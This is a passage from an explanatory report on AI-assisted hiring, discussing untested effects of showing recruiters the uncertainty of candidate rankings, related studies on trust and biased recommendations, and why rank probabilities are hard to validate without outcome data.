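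### No test on hiring decisions

The workshop participants gave opinions but did not use the prototype to choose candidates, which Nair and colleagues leave to future studies. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured whom recruiters choose when they are shown the uncertainty about individual candidates.

The closest studies varied information other than the uncertainty of individual rankings. Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw one accuracy figure for all applicants. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) varied whether participants acting as hiring managers could see the AI's reasoning. Seeing it increased their trust but led them to use less of the knowledge that only they had. A pilot described in J-PAL's *Combining AI and Human Judgement to Improve Labor Market Matching* will give some hiring managers reports that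 compare applicants with similar and dissimilar employees. These reports could help managers judge an applicant's fit, but they do not state how uncertain a recommendation is.

Researchers could adapt the experiment with biased recommendations to fill the gap. Its four qualified candidates were about equally good, so an accurate display would give them nearly the same rank probabilities. Researchers could show everyone the biased recommendations and show a random half the rank probabilities too. If that half followed the bias less, that would show they had used the evidence of a near tie. The experiment should also include rounds in which one candidate is clearly better, because a useful display should not make people ignore good advice.

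### Why the probabilities are hard to check

Even if recruiters responded sensibly to rank probabilities, an employer would struggle to find out whether the probabilities were accurate. As with refused borrowers, nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. A bank can at least compare its scores with the repayments it sees, but to check a candidate's 30% chance of being among the best 50 of 1,000, an employer would have to know who the best 50 were. If it hires Ana and rejects Ben, and Ana does well, it still doesn't know whether Ben would have done better.

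The standard for judging candidates can also change during a search. Recruiters at the workshop said they often go back to the business to amend the job specification, and refine their criteria as they talk to candidates. The best candidate under the original specification may not be the best under the final one.

Outcome data are often incomplete even for the people an employer hires. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes a trial by Jabarian and Henkel that randomised 67,056 applications. Candidates interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human, and 18% more likely to start and stay for at least a month. But the productivity records covered only some of the people hired, and staying for a month is a poor measure of job performance. Outside researchers may get no data at all. Aylin Caliskan,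 the senior author of the experiment with biased recommendations, says in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* that real hiring data are almost impossible to access because of privacy concerns.

Dell'Acqua avoided these problems by using applicants who had all taken the same mathematics test. Researchers could check rank probabilities in the same way. They would hide the test results from the model, find everyone to whom it gave about a 30% chance of being in the top 50, and see whether about 30% of them were. This would work only for abilities that a test can measure. For other abilities, interviewers who don't know the ranks could compare a random sample of lower-ranked candidates with those at the top of the list. Their judgments would also be imperfect, but they would cover some people who normally wouldn't be interviewed because of their rank.
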